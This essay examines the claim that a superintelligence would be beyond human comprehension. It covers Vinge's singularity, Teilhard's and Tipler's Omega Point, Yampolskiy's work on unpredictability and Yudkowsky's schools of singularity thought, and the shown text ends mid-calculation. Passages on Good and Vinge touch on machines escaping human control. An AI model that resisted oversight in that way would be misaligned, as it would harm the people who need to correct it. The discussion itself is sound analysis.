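# The "Omega Point" Singularity and the Claim That a Greater Intelligence Would Be Beyond Human Comprehension

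## What it means to call a mind incomprehensible

Some writers in futurism, philosophy and artificial intelligence hold that a sufficiently great intelligence would be beyond human comprehension. They think that past some point, humans could no longer understand what a more intelligent agent was doing or what would become of the world they shared with it. Writers call this point the "Omega Point" or the "Singularity", terms that originally had different meanings. "Omega Point" comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who used it for a final state in which evolving minds converge. "Singularity", in the relevant sense, comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who used it for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future would stop working.

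"Comprehend" has several meanings. An observer who fails to comprehend an agent may be unable to predict its actions, follow its explanations, imagine its experience, judge how capable it is, or foresee the world it will make. People who call superior minds incomprehensible often shift from one of these meanings to another. The failures have different causes, and some happen every day with things that are no more intelligent than a human, or not intelligent at all.

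### Intelligence and superintelligence

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on the common features of many proposed definitions to define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is any situation or problem that the agent can act on and that gives it something to perceive in return. Reasoning, planning and memory count only because they help an agent reach its goals, and Legg and Hutter allow that other agents might succeed through capacities that humans lack. An observer can therefore call an agent intelligent because of its results, without knowing how it achieves them.

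The definition of intelligence is not settled. *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026) reports an argument by Rosenbloom that existing definitions describe three different things: rational action in the present, rational action with lifelong learning added, and a full inventory of capacities that includes language, social life and feelings. The inventory would make an agent's feelings part of its intelligence, which is awkward for the present subject because what an agent can do and what it is like to be that agent are separate questions. Legg and Hutter's definition keeps them separate.

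A superintelligence, roughly as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an agent that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and left open how anyone might build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community on the ground that they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". More recent usage is more demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. No single employee can follow everything that a large organisation does, so part of the gap between a person and such a system already exists between an employee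 and their employer.

The two main kinds of superintelligence have different implications for whether humans could understand it. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this "weak superhumanity" and imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. At that ratio, one day for the jailers gives the prisoner about 2,700 years of thought. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human, not just faster, which Vinge called "strong superhumanity". He doubted that speed alone could produce it, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years as a dog.

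Given enough time, a human could follow every step in a speed superintelligence's reasoning, but might be unable to follow a quality superintelligence however long they had. This distinction may not last, however. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, gives his view that each form could eventually lead to the other, so a mind that was only faster than ours might build a qualitatively better one.

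### Five different failures

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to say precisely and consistently which actions a system will take, even for someone who knows its goals. Under this definition, forecasts can still beat chance. He adds that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but is not the same thing.

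*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) calls a decision unexplainable if no account of it can be both fully accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate account. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. A complete explanation would list every fact and every weight in the network, but would help nobody understand the decision. A short one would mention the two most important facts and omit the other ninety-eight, which also affected the decision.

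This is a very demanding standard. A small loan-scoring program fails it, and so do people, who, as Yampolskiy points out, cannot explain how they recognise a face. Failing it therefore does not distinguish a greater mind from an ordinary opaque one. A better test is whether an observer given a correct explanation can understand it well enough to see why the decision was right. A mind is incomprehensible in the strict sense when the observer cannot do this.

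Being unable to imagine another creature's experience is a separate matter. In the classic statement of this problem, *What is it like to be a bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) argued that human imagination draws on human experience, which contains nothing like sonar. A person can picture hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but they are then imagining only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does.

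An observer may also be unable to tell how capable an agent is. Legg and Hutter note that an IQ score only ranks a person against a larger group of people, so it is poorly suited to machines that might far outperform that group. Tests also reflect how their designers think. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so an examiner who used only visual puzzles would underestimate their ability.

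The last sense of incomprehensibility concerns the future. Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", meaning models of human affairs as a whole. This claim is about the world after a superintelligence arrives, and the agent's next move is at most a small part of that.

### Four test cases

A chess engine, the weather, a bat and a tax return show how far these claims come apart.

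| | Predict what happens next? | Follow a correct explanation? | Imagine the experience? | Judge the ability? | Foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine, for a club player | No | Often | Probably none to imagine | Yes | Yes: the engine wins |
| Weather, for a forecaster | For some days | Yes | None to imagine | No goals, so no ability | In outline |
| Bat hunting by sonar, for a zoologist | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
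| Parent applying the tax code, for a child of five | Roughly | No | Partly | No | Hardly |

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know what it would play on a given turn. As Yampolskiy observes, they could predict only that it would try to win, which it did. Being able to predict the outcome but not the moves is called Vingean uncertainty. Moves that are hard to predict can still be comprehensible. In Yampolskiy's example, an engine that gives up its queen can show that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves, and a patient club player can check the line on a board. We can also measure an engine's strength without understanding any of its moves, because its Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, predicts how often it will beat a given opponent.

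Unpredictability by itself is not evidence of intelligence, let alone superior intelligence. The weather has no mind, yet forecasters cannot predict its day-to-day detail more than about two weeks ahead, even though the physics of air and water is known and winter reliably follows autumn.

Nagel's bat is much less intelligent, by Legg and Hutter's definition, than the zoologist who studies it, yet she cannot know what its experience is like. Nagel says that human scientists can still investigate the bat's nervous system like any other object, and he thinks Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will while having no idea what it is like to be human. He finds the same barrier between people, since the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is inaccessible to him. The barrier depends on how similar the observer is to the creature observed, so although a superintelligence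 might well have an inner life that no human could imagine, its greater intelligence would not be the reason.

The child at the kitchen table has nearly the opposite difficulties. She can predict that her father will sit down with his papers, sigh, and send off a form, and she has a fair idea of what it is like to be bored. But she cannot understand any correct explanation of deductible expenses, or tell a competent accountant from a fraud. Yampolskiy uses the similar case of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and hears about a seed and an egg. He concludes that an explanation's usefulness depends on who is trying to understand it.

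None of the four remakes the observer's surroundings, so they are only a weak test of the claim about the future. They do show that this claim cannot simply follow from the claim about actions.

These examples also show that each failure is relative to an observer with a certain amount of time and certain tools. The child may grow up to be a tax lawyer. Forecasters with satellites and computers see further ahead than their predecessors did, so their prediction horizon, the limit beyond which an observer cannot usefully forecast, has moved. A club player with an identical copy of a chess engine, run under identical conditions, may reproduce its moves exactly without playing any better than before. Calling something "incomprehensible" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom, and with how much time and what tools. The claim that no human being could ever follow an argument, with any amount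 of help, is much stronger than the claim that no unaided person could follow it in an afternoon, and examples of the second are weak evidence for the first.

Yampolskiy does make the stronger claim. He thinks it would be easier to teach quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves than for a superintelligence to explain some of its decisions to the smartest human, and he predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. He assumes the size of the gap that the comparison with the child is supposed to establish. The IQ argument is weaker still, because IQ measures rank within a population. On the usual scale, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10²³ would score that high, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. The absence of such scores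 therefore follows from how the scale works and isn't evidence about which concepts a human can grasp.

### The borrowed physics

"Singularity" and "event horizon" are physics terms with different meanings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* explains that a singularity in mathematics is a point where an equation tends towards infinity and stops giving useful results. In the physics of gravity, it is a breakdown in the structure of spacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists regard the singularities predicted by general relativity as a sign that the theory's description is failing, though others see the prospect of new phenomena in them. An event horizon is the boundary of a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, so no signal from inside reaches an observer outside.

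Growth curves can have singularities too, but fewer of them do than popular usage suggests. If some quantity x, such as the capability of AI systems, grows in proportion to its own size, then dx/dt = kx. This is exponential growth, and x is finite at every date. If the percentage growth rate itself rises in proportion to x, then dx/dt = kx². Starting from x₀, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). Genewein and colleagues point out that only this second, hyperbolic kind of growth leads to a singularity, and that in natural finite systems friction usually bends the curve into an S shape long before then. An infinity in the equation would mean that the equation had stopped applying, but it would not follow that nobody could understand what happened instead.

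Futurists mix the images of the singularity and the horizon. Vinge's discarded models fit the singularity, but in the same essay he writes of science-fiction authors who felt "an opaque wall across the future", which is much closer to a horizon. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* repeats a press account in which Vinge compares the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole". The edge of a black hole is its horizon, and the standard models put the singularity at the centre.

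Mixing the two images matters because they suggest different remedies. Someone may find a better model to replace one that has broken down, but no theory can bring a signal out from behind a horizon. The horizon is also a poor picture of a superintelligence in at least two respects. A black hole's event horizon does not depend on how clever outside observers are or what instruments they have, whereas a prediction horizon depends on both. A superintelligence could also send out many signals, including explanations, and comparing it to a black hole prejudges whether humans could understand them by assuming that there are none.

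### Three schools of singularity talk

The word "Singularity" has acquired other meanings as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing three distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". For each idea, he stated a modest core claim and a strong one.

Advocates of accelerating change, the best known of whom is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observe that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Their strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that can be used to date future inventions fairly precisely. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which minds improve technology, technology improves minds, and the improved minds are then better at improving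 technology. In the strong version, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

The event horizon school is Vinge's, and Yudkowsky identifies it as the original meaning of "singularity". Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman intelligence would do, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable".

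Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer hardware to forecast the year 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived, contradicts two of the strong claims. The strong event horizon claim rules out such forecasts, and under the strong intelligence explosion claim, progress would have outpaced the old trend by then.

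Of the three, only the event horizon claim is about the limits of an observer's understanding, and it is the subject here. An intelligence explosion might produce a greater intelligence, and accelerating change might bring it sooner, but either could happen without making anything incomprehensible. The strong event horizon claim draws a conclusion about the whole future from an example about single actions: to know where Deep Blue would move, one must play at Deep Blue's level. According to the summary on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, one must be as smart as an agent to predict it, so progress after smarter-than-human agents appear will be beyond human comprehension. The summary gives no argument for the step from prediction to comprehension.

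## Teilhard's and Tipler's Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin wrote his main account of the Omega Point, *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), in Peking between June 1938 and June 1940. His Jesuit superiors never let him publish his major works, so the book came out only after his death. In the preface, he asks readers to take it "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", so it is fair to ask what evidence he has for each step of his argument.

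### From molecules to God

Teilhard starts from something most biologists would accept in outline, that animals with more elaborate nervous systems have richer mental lives. He turns this into a "law of complexity and consciousness", in which a better organised structure always goes with a more developed consciousness, and he applies it to all matter. He draws an analogy with radium, whose radioactivity physicists could have dismissed as the quirk of one substance, but which led them to something general about atoms. Human inner experience, he argues, must likewise be the conspicuous form of something present everywhere, so even a molecule has a trace of it. This extrapolation from brains to molecules is not strong, since many properties, such as being liquid, belong to arrangements of particles and not to the particles themselves.

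In humans, consciousness became able to reflect on itself. Since then, Teilhard says, human bodies have changed little and evolution has continued through culture. He suspects that the individual brain has reached its organic limits, so further growth must come from minds joining together. He calls the layer of thought that now covers the Earth the "noosphere", by analogy with the biosphere, the layer of life. The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition, explains that the Earth's shape matters because people and their ideas keep running into one another on a sphere, whereas they would spread out thinly on an unlimited surface.

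Culture does accumulate, and communication has drawn people closer together. Teilhard is again extrapolating when he claims that this process will end by fusing humanity into a single reflecting mind. He grants that a comet, a plague or a war could destroy humanity at any time, but says he has "higher reasons" for being sure that none of them will. He thinks the universe would be absurd if it produced thought and then let it fail, a claim no biologist could establish.

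Teilhard argues that if evolution moves towards consciousness, it should culminate in a supreme consciousness, Omega, which must be personal because personality is the highest form of consciousness we know. The minds that join Omega do not dissolve but become more fully themselves, as he thinks lovers do. He gives Omega four attributes: autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. "Actuality" means that Omega already exists, because only love can unite minds without crushing them and nobody can love something that does not yet exist. "Irreversibility" means that Omega outlasts the Earth, because a goal that must one day perish would not satisfy the people working towards it. Both arguments infer what exists from what humans need. At the end of the world, in Teilhard's account, the noosphere reaches a critical point, breaks away from its material base and rests on "God-Omega", though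 he leaves open whether all of humanity joins Omega or only the part that chooses to.

These last steps are theology. In his epilogue Teilhard says he would probably never have proposed the hypothesis if he had not already found its model in his faith. *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin*, a sympathetic article, repeats a suggestion that the vision came to him by intuition when he was a boy. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, whom McCall quotes in *With Sir Julian's Blessing*, judged him a Christian mystic first and a scientist second. A hypothesis that begins this way can still be a good one, but this one has little else to support its conclusion.

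### Medawar's review

The English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* had a warm reception. Towers recorded in *Teilhard de Chardin* that one newspaper critic thought it might be the book of the century. But the biologist Peter Medawar, in a review of the same title in the philosophy journal *Mind* in January 1961, wrote that most of it was nonsense and excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself".

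Medawar mocks Teilhard, but he also makes precise objections. Teilhard uses "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority these words have in physics. He says that complexity rises in geometrical progression from single cells to large animals, but complexity is not a quantity that can be measured in that way. He finds a main axis of evolution leading towards brains only by setting plants aside and passing quickly over insects. Medawar's most charitable reading is that Teilhard's spiritual energy is what engineers call information content. A fertilised human egg does carry richer instructions than a bacterium, but that is no reason to call the difference consciousness.

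Teilhard had died in 1955 and could not answer, but the philosopher Eric Steinhart has since offered what amounts to a repair. In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, Steinhart (2008) drops the idea of conscious particles and replaces consciousness with computation. He measures an object's complexity by its "logical depth", which is roughly how long a computer would need to generate the object from its shortest program. A crystal is shallow because a short program can quickly generate its repeating pattern. A random string is also shallow because its program contains the whole string and only has to copy it out. An organism is deep because its structure records a long history.

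This supplies the missing measure, at least in principle, but it doesn't show that evolution has a privileged axis. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without evolving towards brains, and no measure of depth implies that the lineages that did must continue in that direction. Steinhart concedes that any Omega Point theory is difficult to defend. By contrast, Wikipedia's *The Phenomenon of Man* (2019) quotes the evolutionist David Sloan Wilson as holding that evolutionary theory shows the Omega Point to be achievable in the foreseeable future. That may be true of worldwide cooperation, but evolutionary theory does not cover minds that no longer depend on matter.

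### Tipler's collapsing universe

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, kept Teilhard's term but replaced his mechanism with a cosmological one. He developed the idea with John Barrow in a 1986 book and then alone in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) sets out the steps of the argument.

The universe is "closed", meaning that its volume is finite but has no edge, just as the surface of a ball has a finite area but no edge. Eventually it stops expanding, collapses and ends in a singularity. By then intelligent life, probably in the form of machines, has spread through it and draws its energy from the collapse. In a closed universe the total energy is zero, because the negative energy of gravity exactly balances the positive energy of matter and radiation. Gravitational energy is inversely proportional to size, so it falls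 toward minus infinity as the universe shrinks to nothing, and the energy available to life rises without limit to balance it.

An unguided collapse would be useless to life, because event horizons would form and cut regions off from one another. Life therefore has to steer the collapse so that light can travel all the way around the universe in one direction, then in another, and so on without end. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, Tipler says that this takes infinitely many separate manipulations, and that life must therefore process an infinite amount of information before the end. With no horizons left, the final boundary of the universe is a single point, which he calls the Omega Point.

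Tipler expects the computers of the far future to emulate everyone who has ever lived, which he regards as the resurrection of the dead. The London Review of Books piece on *The Physics of Immortality* describes his final state as a divine culmination that unifies an infinite collection of loving minds.

### Endless computation in a finite time

A toy case shows how a universe with a finite future could hold an unlimited number of thoughts. Let t be the time left before the end, in seconds, and suppose that all the computers in the universe together perform k/t operations per second, where k is a fixed number. Between the moment when T seconds remain and the moment when ε seconds remain, they perform

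N = ∫ (k/t) dt, taken from ε to T, = k ln(T/ε).

As ε shrinks towards zero, N grows without limit, even though T is finite. Each halving of the remaining time adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, to N, and there is no last halving. Tipler measures time near the end by experiences instead of seconds, and by that measure life goes on for ever.

The result depends on how fast the rate grows. If it were k/√t, the computers would still speed up without limit, but the total would be only 2k√T. At k/t the total is infinite, but it grows extremely slowly. One second before the end, the rate is k operations per second. Between then and the point when about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds remain (the Planck time, a scale at which physicists expect general relativity to fail), the computers complete roughly 100k operations, or 100 seconds' work at the starting speed. A steeper curve gives a larger total by that point, but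 still a finite one, so the infinite part of the computation always falls in the last instants, where Tipler has to assume that general relativity holds far beyond the conditions in which it has been tested.

### Does physics require an Omega Point?

Tipler first offered this as a possibility, but later argued that the known laws of physics require it. According to quantum mechanics, the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, so information never disappears. Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole would destroy information if it evaporated completely. Black holes would have time to evaporate in a universe that expanded for ever, so Tipler concludes that the universe must recollapse. He argues that there can be no horizons during the collapse, because they would force entropy down to zero and break the second law of thermodynamics. But a collapse without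 horizons is infinitely improbable unless something brings it about, so he concludes that life must survive to the end and steer the collapse.

The astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, himself included, do not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler answered that most of them have yet to explain how information gets out of a black hole, and that every explanation except his own needs new physical laws. Even if he is right, his last step is strange. His premises lead to an infinitely improbable universe, which would normally be a reason to doubt one of them, but he concludes instead that someone will make the improbable thing happen.

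The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's 1994 book in *Nature* and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". *Colonising the Galaxies*, which quotes the review, raises the possibility that Ellis had a religious motive. He may have had one, but his charge that Tipler ignored the normal constraints of scientific discipline does not depend on it. Other readers were kinder. York, in *Something to Offend Everyone*, thought the book challenged physics, theology and common sense but still found it stimulating, while Birtel criticised some of Tipler's critics as well as Tipler.

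### The accelerating universe

Astronomical observations damaged Tipler's theory more than the reviewers did. In 1998 astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, whereas Tipler's theory requires it to stop and reverse. *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis* (1999) concluded that his conditions for endless information processing seem to fail in any universe where empty space has energy, which is the usual explanation of the acceleration. Endless expansion would not make endless processing possible either. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports an argument by the physicists Krauss and Starkman that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations on a finite supply of energy, because erasing information uses energy.

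Tipler writes that if the expansion of the universe accelerates for ever, life will die out and his theory is false, but he argues that life will stop the acceleration. He attributes the acceleration to two enormous contributions to the energy of empty space, one positive and one negative, which almost cancel. In his view, they don't cancel completely because the universe contains more matter than antimatter. He expects our descendants to want to convert matter entirely into energy, since fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. As they used up the matter, the two contributions would cancel completely, the acceleration would end, and the universe would recollapse.

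Matter has to be burned in this way everywhere, but travellers from Earth could never get further than about 10 billion light years. Tipler therefore infers that other civilisations must be burning it too, roughly one in each region of that size. *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) argues that physics is consistent only if intelligent life exists, because without it the expansion of the universe would never stop accelerating.

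Some of Tipler's theory is testable. He predicts that the microwave radiation left over from the early universe should pass through certain filters more easily than ordinary heat radiation of the same temperature. But his *Genesis* assumes the exact cancellation instead of deriving it, and his main reason for believing in the distant civilisations is that the theory needs them. In 2025 a group of astronomers argued, against the prevailing view, that the universe's expansion is already slowing and could end in a collapse. If they are right, that removes one objection to Tipler's theory, but intelligent life would still have to steer the collapse.

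### Who borrowed the idea

The physicist David Deutsch, who later argued that humans are "universal explainers" able to understand anything that can be understood, accepted Tipler's physics but rejected his religious conclusions. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he treated the Omega Point as a class of cosmological models in which space and time are finite but memory, energy and the number of computational steps are not. By 2011 he had rejected the cosmology too, saying that observations had ruled it out.

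Futurists borrowed the Omega Point more loosely. According to Steinhart, the roboticist Hans Moravec drew on Barrow and Tipler. Moravec's proposals included copying human minds into computers and recovering the dead by simulation. Steinhart finds a weaker Omega Point in Kurzweil, who expects intelligence to spread through the universe and approach our conception of God without ever reaching it. Kurzweil's version does not require a final collapse of the universe, because he thinks a sufficiently advanced intelligence will decide the universe's fate.

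In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed major events separated by intervals that seemed to halve each time. He projected that the intervals would shrink to nothing around 2040, a date he called "Omega". He also suggested that the pattern may only reflect people remembering recent events in more detail than distant ones.

### Was Teilhard first?

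Steinhart says that Teilhard was "almost surely" the first to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. Some of Teilhard's writing supports this. He wrote of machines that speed up their own growth, of thought improving the organ that thinks, and of a critical point beyond which humanity passes into another state. Parts of the idea are older, though. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would come to rule humans, and the historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that accelerating thought might reach its limit in 1921. Teilhard may have been the first to combine acceleration with a greater mind, which is a narrower claim than Steinhart's wording suggests.

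Teilhard's critical point is also a different event from Vinge's. Steinhart himself notes that Teilhard places it after the merger of humanity with technology and identifies it with the return of Christ. Teilhard expected an immense period to pass before it happened. The greater mind he envisioned was a united humanity, and his argument does not require anyone to build an intelligence that surpasses its makers.

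The deepest difference is over what anyone can know in advance. Teilhard says that the end of the world "defies imagination" and that it would be absurd to try to describe it, but he thinks we can foresee its significance and general form, and he lists Omega's attributes. Huxley was more cautious, and suggested in a footnote that Omega might be better understood as a state beyond which human imagination cannot at present reach. Tipler gives the final state a shape, an energy supply and a moral character. He is confident because he thinks the laws of physics bind every mind, however great, so a human who knows the laws can work out what such a mind must do to survive. His forecast ran into trouble because of a measurement of exploding stars, not because future minds are incomprehensible. Vinge's view would rule out both men's forecasts, because if human models of the future fail as soon as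 a greater intelligence appears, nobody now alive can say what such minds will have made of the universe billions of years later.

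## How Vinge's singularity became a limit on human foresight

Vinge came to this view gradually and later traced its origins. The earliest forerunner he quotes is a 1958 memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam about his friend John von Neumann, who helped design the early electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, people could not go on living in the ways they were used to.

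Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his essay, and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. But in a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he credited von Neumann with the idea that the future would become unknowable. The sentence Ulam wrote down is weaker, because human affairs as we know them can end without the future becoming unknowable. Farming, for example, ended the foraging life across most of the world, but the farmers understood their new way of life.

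The idea of a superhuman mind came from a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine could be a better designer than its makers and still find the next improvement harder than they found the last one. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, later called this the key issue and named it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

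Vinge complained that Good described runaway growth in machine intelligence but did not pursue its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His point concerns control, but Good's paper also bears on comprehension, and it suggests that humans could understand at least some of what the machine said. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that makes sense only if humans could follow what it told them.

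### A story nobody could write

Vinge came to the idea that humans could not understand a greater mind by writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He began with an easier story, "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee called Norman who is wired to a computer, absorbs all the files of the United States government and escapes. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought it. Vinge then tried a story closer to his original idea. Campbell rejected it, and began his letter by telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

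Vinge concluded from this that writers should keep superhumans offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. Norman already fitted this advice, since his memory holds a nation's secrets but he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, and readers have no trouble following him. Vinge had extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", and he came to think that anyone who tries to look past the creation of a greater intelligence must fall into the same abyss.

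Classics of Science Fiction, a blog, calls Campbell's idea silly and points out that he had himself published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and many other stories about superhuman intelligence. On this view, a writer can describe what a superhuman perceives and does without sharing its inner life. That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can write about superhumans at all, but it doesn't answer the narrower claim, which Campbell may have intended, that nobody can invent a superhuman's thoughts. For example, a novelist can say that a character proves a theorem no mathematician has been able to prove, but can't print the proof without finding it first.

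But even the narrower claim is about producing thoughts, and the same novelist might well follow the proof if shown it. Many people who could never have discovered relativity have learned it from a textbook. The rejection letter therefore supports the claim that a greater intelligence would be unpredictable, but not the claim that it would be incomprehensible in the strict sense that humans couldn't follow a correct explanation.

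### From the *Omni* column to the 1993 essay

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote about 900 words on it for the magazine *Omni*. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. When this happens, he wrote, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

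The column moves from greater intelligence to a world beyond understanding in two sentences, with no argument in between. Its evidence is that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and needed an intervening nuclear war to keep the world intelligible in any story set more than a century ahead. But rapid change is enough to explain this difficulty. A novelist in 1880 would also have described 1980 poorly, though no superhuman mind was at work in that century. Vinge later answered that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, which assumes that the coming minds will be as far beyond humans as Twain was beyond a dog.

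The essay of 1993, which Vinge presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, gives the argument in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology will soon create an intelligence greater than human intelligence.
2. When a greater intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster.
3. That progress will include the creation of still greater intelligence, in still less time.
4. Human models of the future will therefore fail.

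Vinge argued that greater intelligence was coming and listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. He added that if a machine can equal a human, people will soon build one that does better. He said no government could stop them, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

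Vinge was not certain that the singularity would happen. He mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, and the possibility that single neurons compute so much that the computers of 1992 were ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If the singularity failed to arrive, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate hardware design.

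Vinge bases his prediction of faster progress on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and a machine could do this faster still. This is plausible, but thinking speed is only one influence on the pace of progress. Economic growth sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, even though the human brain ran at much the same speed. Growth presumably sped up because there were more people, with better tools and more knowledge to build on.

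To support the self-reinforcing step, Vinge said only that there "seems no reason" why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities. This repeats Good's argument and leaves the same question about returns open.

### The missing premise

If all three premises are true, the conclusion that "our old models must be discarded" may be true as well, but it could mean either that the models people now use will stop working or that no model a human could ever hold would work. Only the second is a limit on human understanding. An example of the first is Thomas Malthus's 1798 model of an economy in which population growth consumed every gain in food production. It fitted the past fairly well but failed as industry spread, and economists replaced it with better models.

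Vinge's own example of the prisoner shows that the premises do not support the stronger reading. In a world whose only new minds were like the prisoner, human in everything except speed, technology would have created those minds, and they would make progress faster and build still faster successors. Ordinary people's forecasts would fail, since a century's worth of events might fit into an afternoon. Yet a patient historian could later read the records and understand each step, because every step would be something a human could have thought.

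The argument needs another premise to get from failed forecasts to a world beyond understanding. It must assume that a human-level mind cannot form a usable picture of what minds above some higher level are doing, even with time and help. Vinge had something like this premise in mind when he wrote that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, and that too much speculation used the weak kind. He supports it only with comparisons to animals, including a dog whose mind runs at high speed. When he asks what happens a month or two after the singularity, he says he has "only analogies to point to", mainly the rise of humankind.

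Vinge also describes in some detail the world that is supposed to be beyond human understanding. He says its minds will communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He calls these essential features of the singularity, and thinks that some notions of ethics will still apply. His description might be wrong, but it implies that he thinks humans can know something about that world.

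Vinge went further in interviews. Elon University's database of predictions records him telling *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He later softened this position, but the stronger version spread. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has complained that the mere prospect of a singularity leads people to treat events a few decades away as "not just unknown, but unknowable", and so to value speed over responsibility.

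### Yudkowsky's doubling sum

Eliezer Yudkowsky put the claim most strongly, in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay he published at seventeen. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), his announcement of the essay to a mailing list, he promised to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He wrote that the essay explains why discussing life after the singularity is futile and offers an interim meaning of life, which is to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

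The essay opens with a calculation, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces. Computing speed doubles every two years. It doubles because people work on it, so the two years are really two years of work. Once the workers are themselves computers, they are two years as the computers experience them, and a computer that thinks twice as fast gets through them in one. Starting from machines at the human level, the doublings take

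2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

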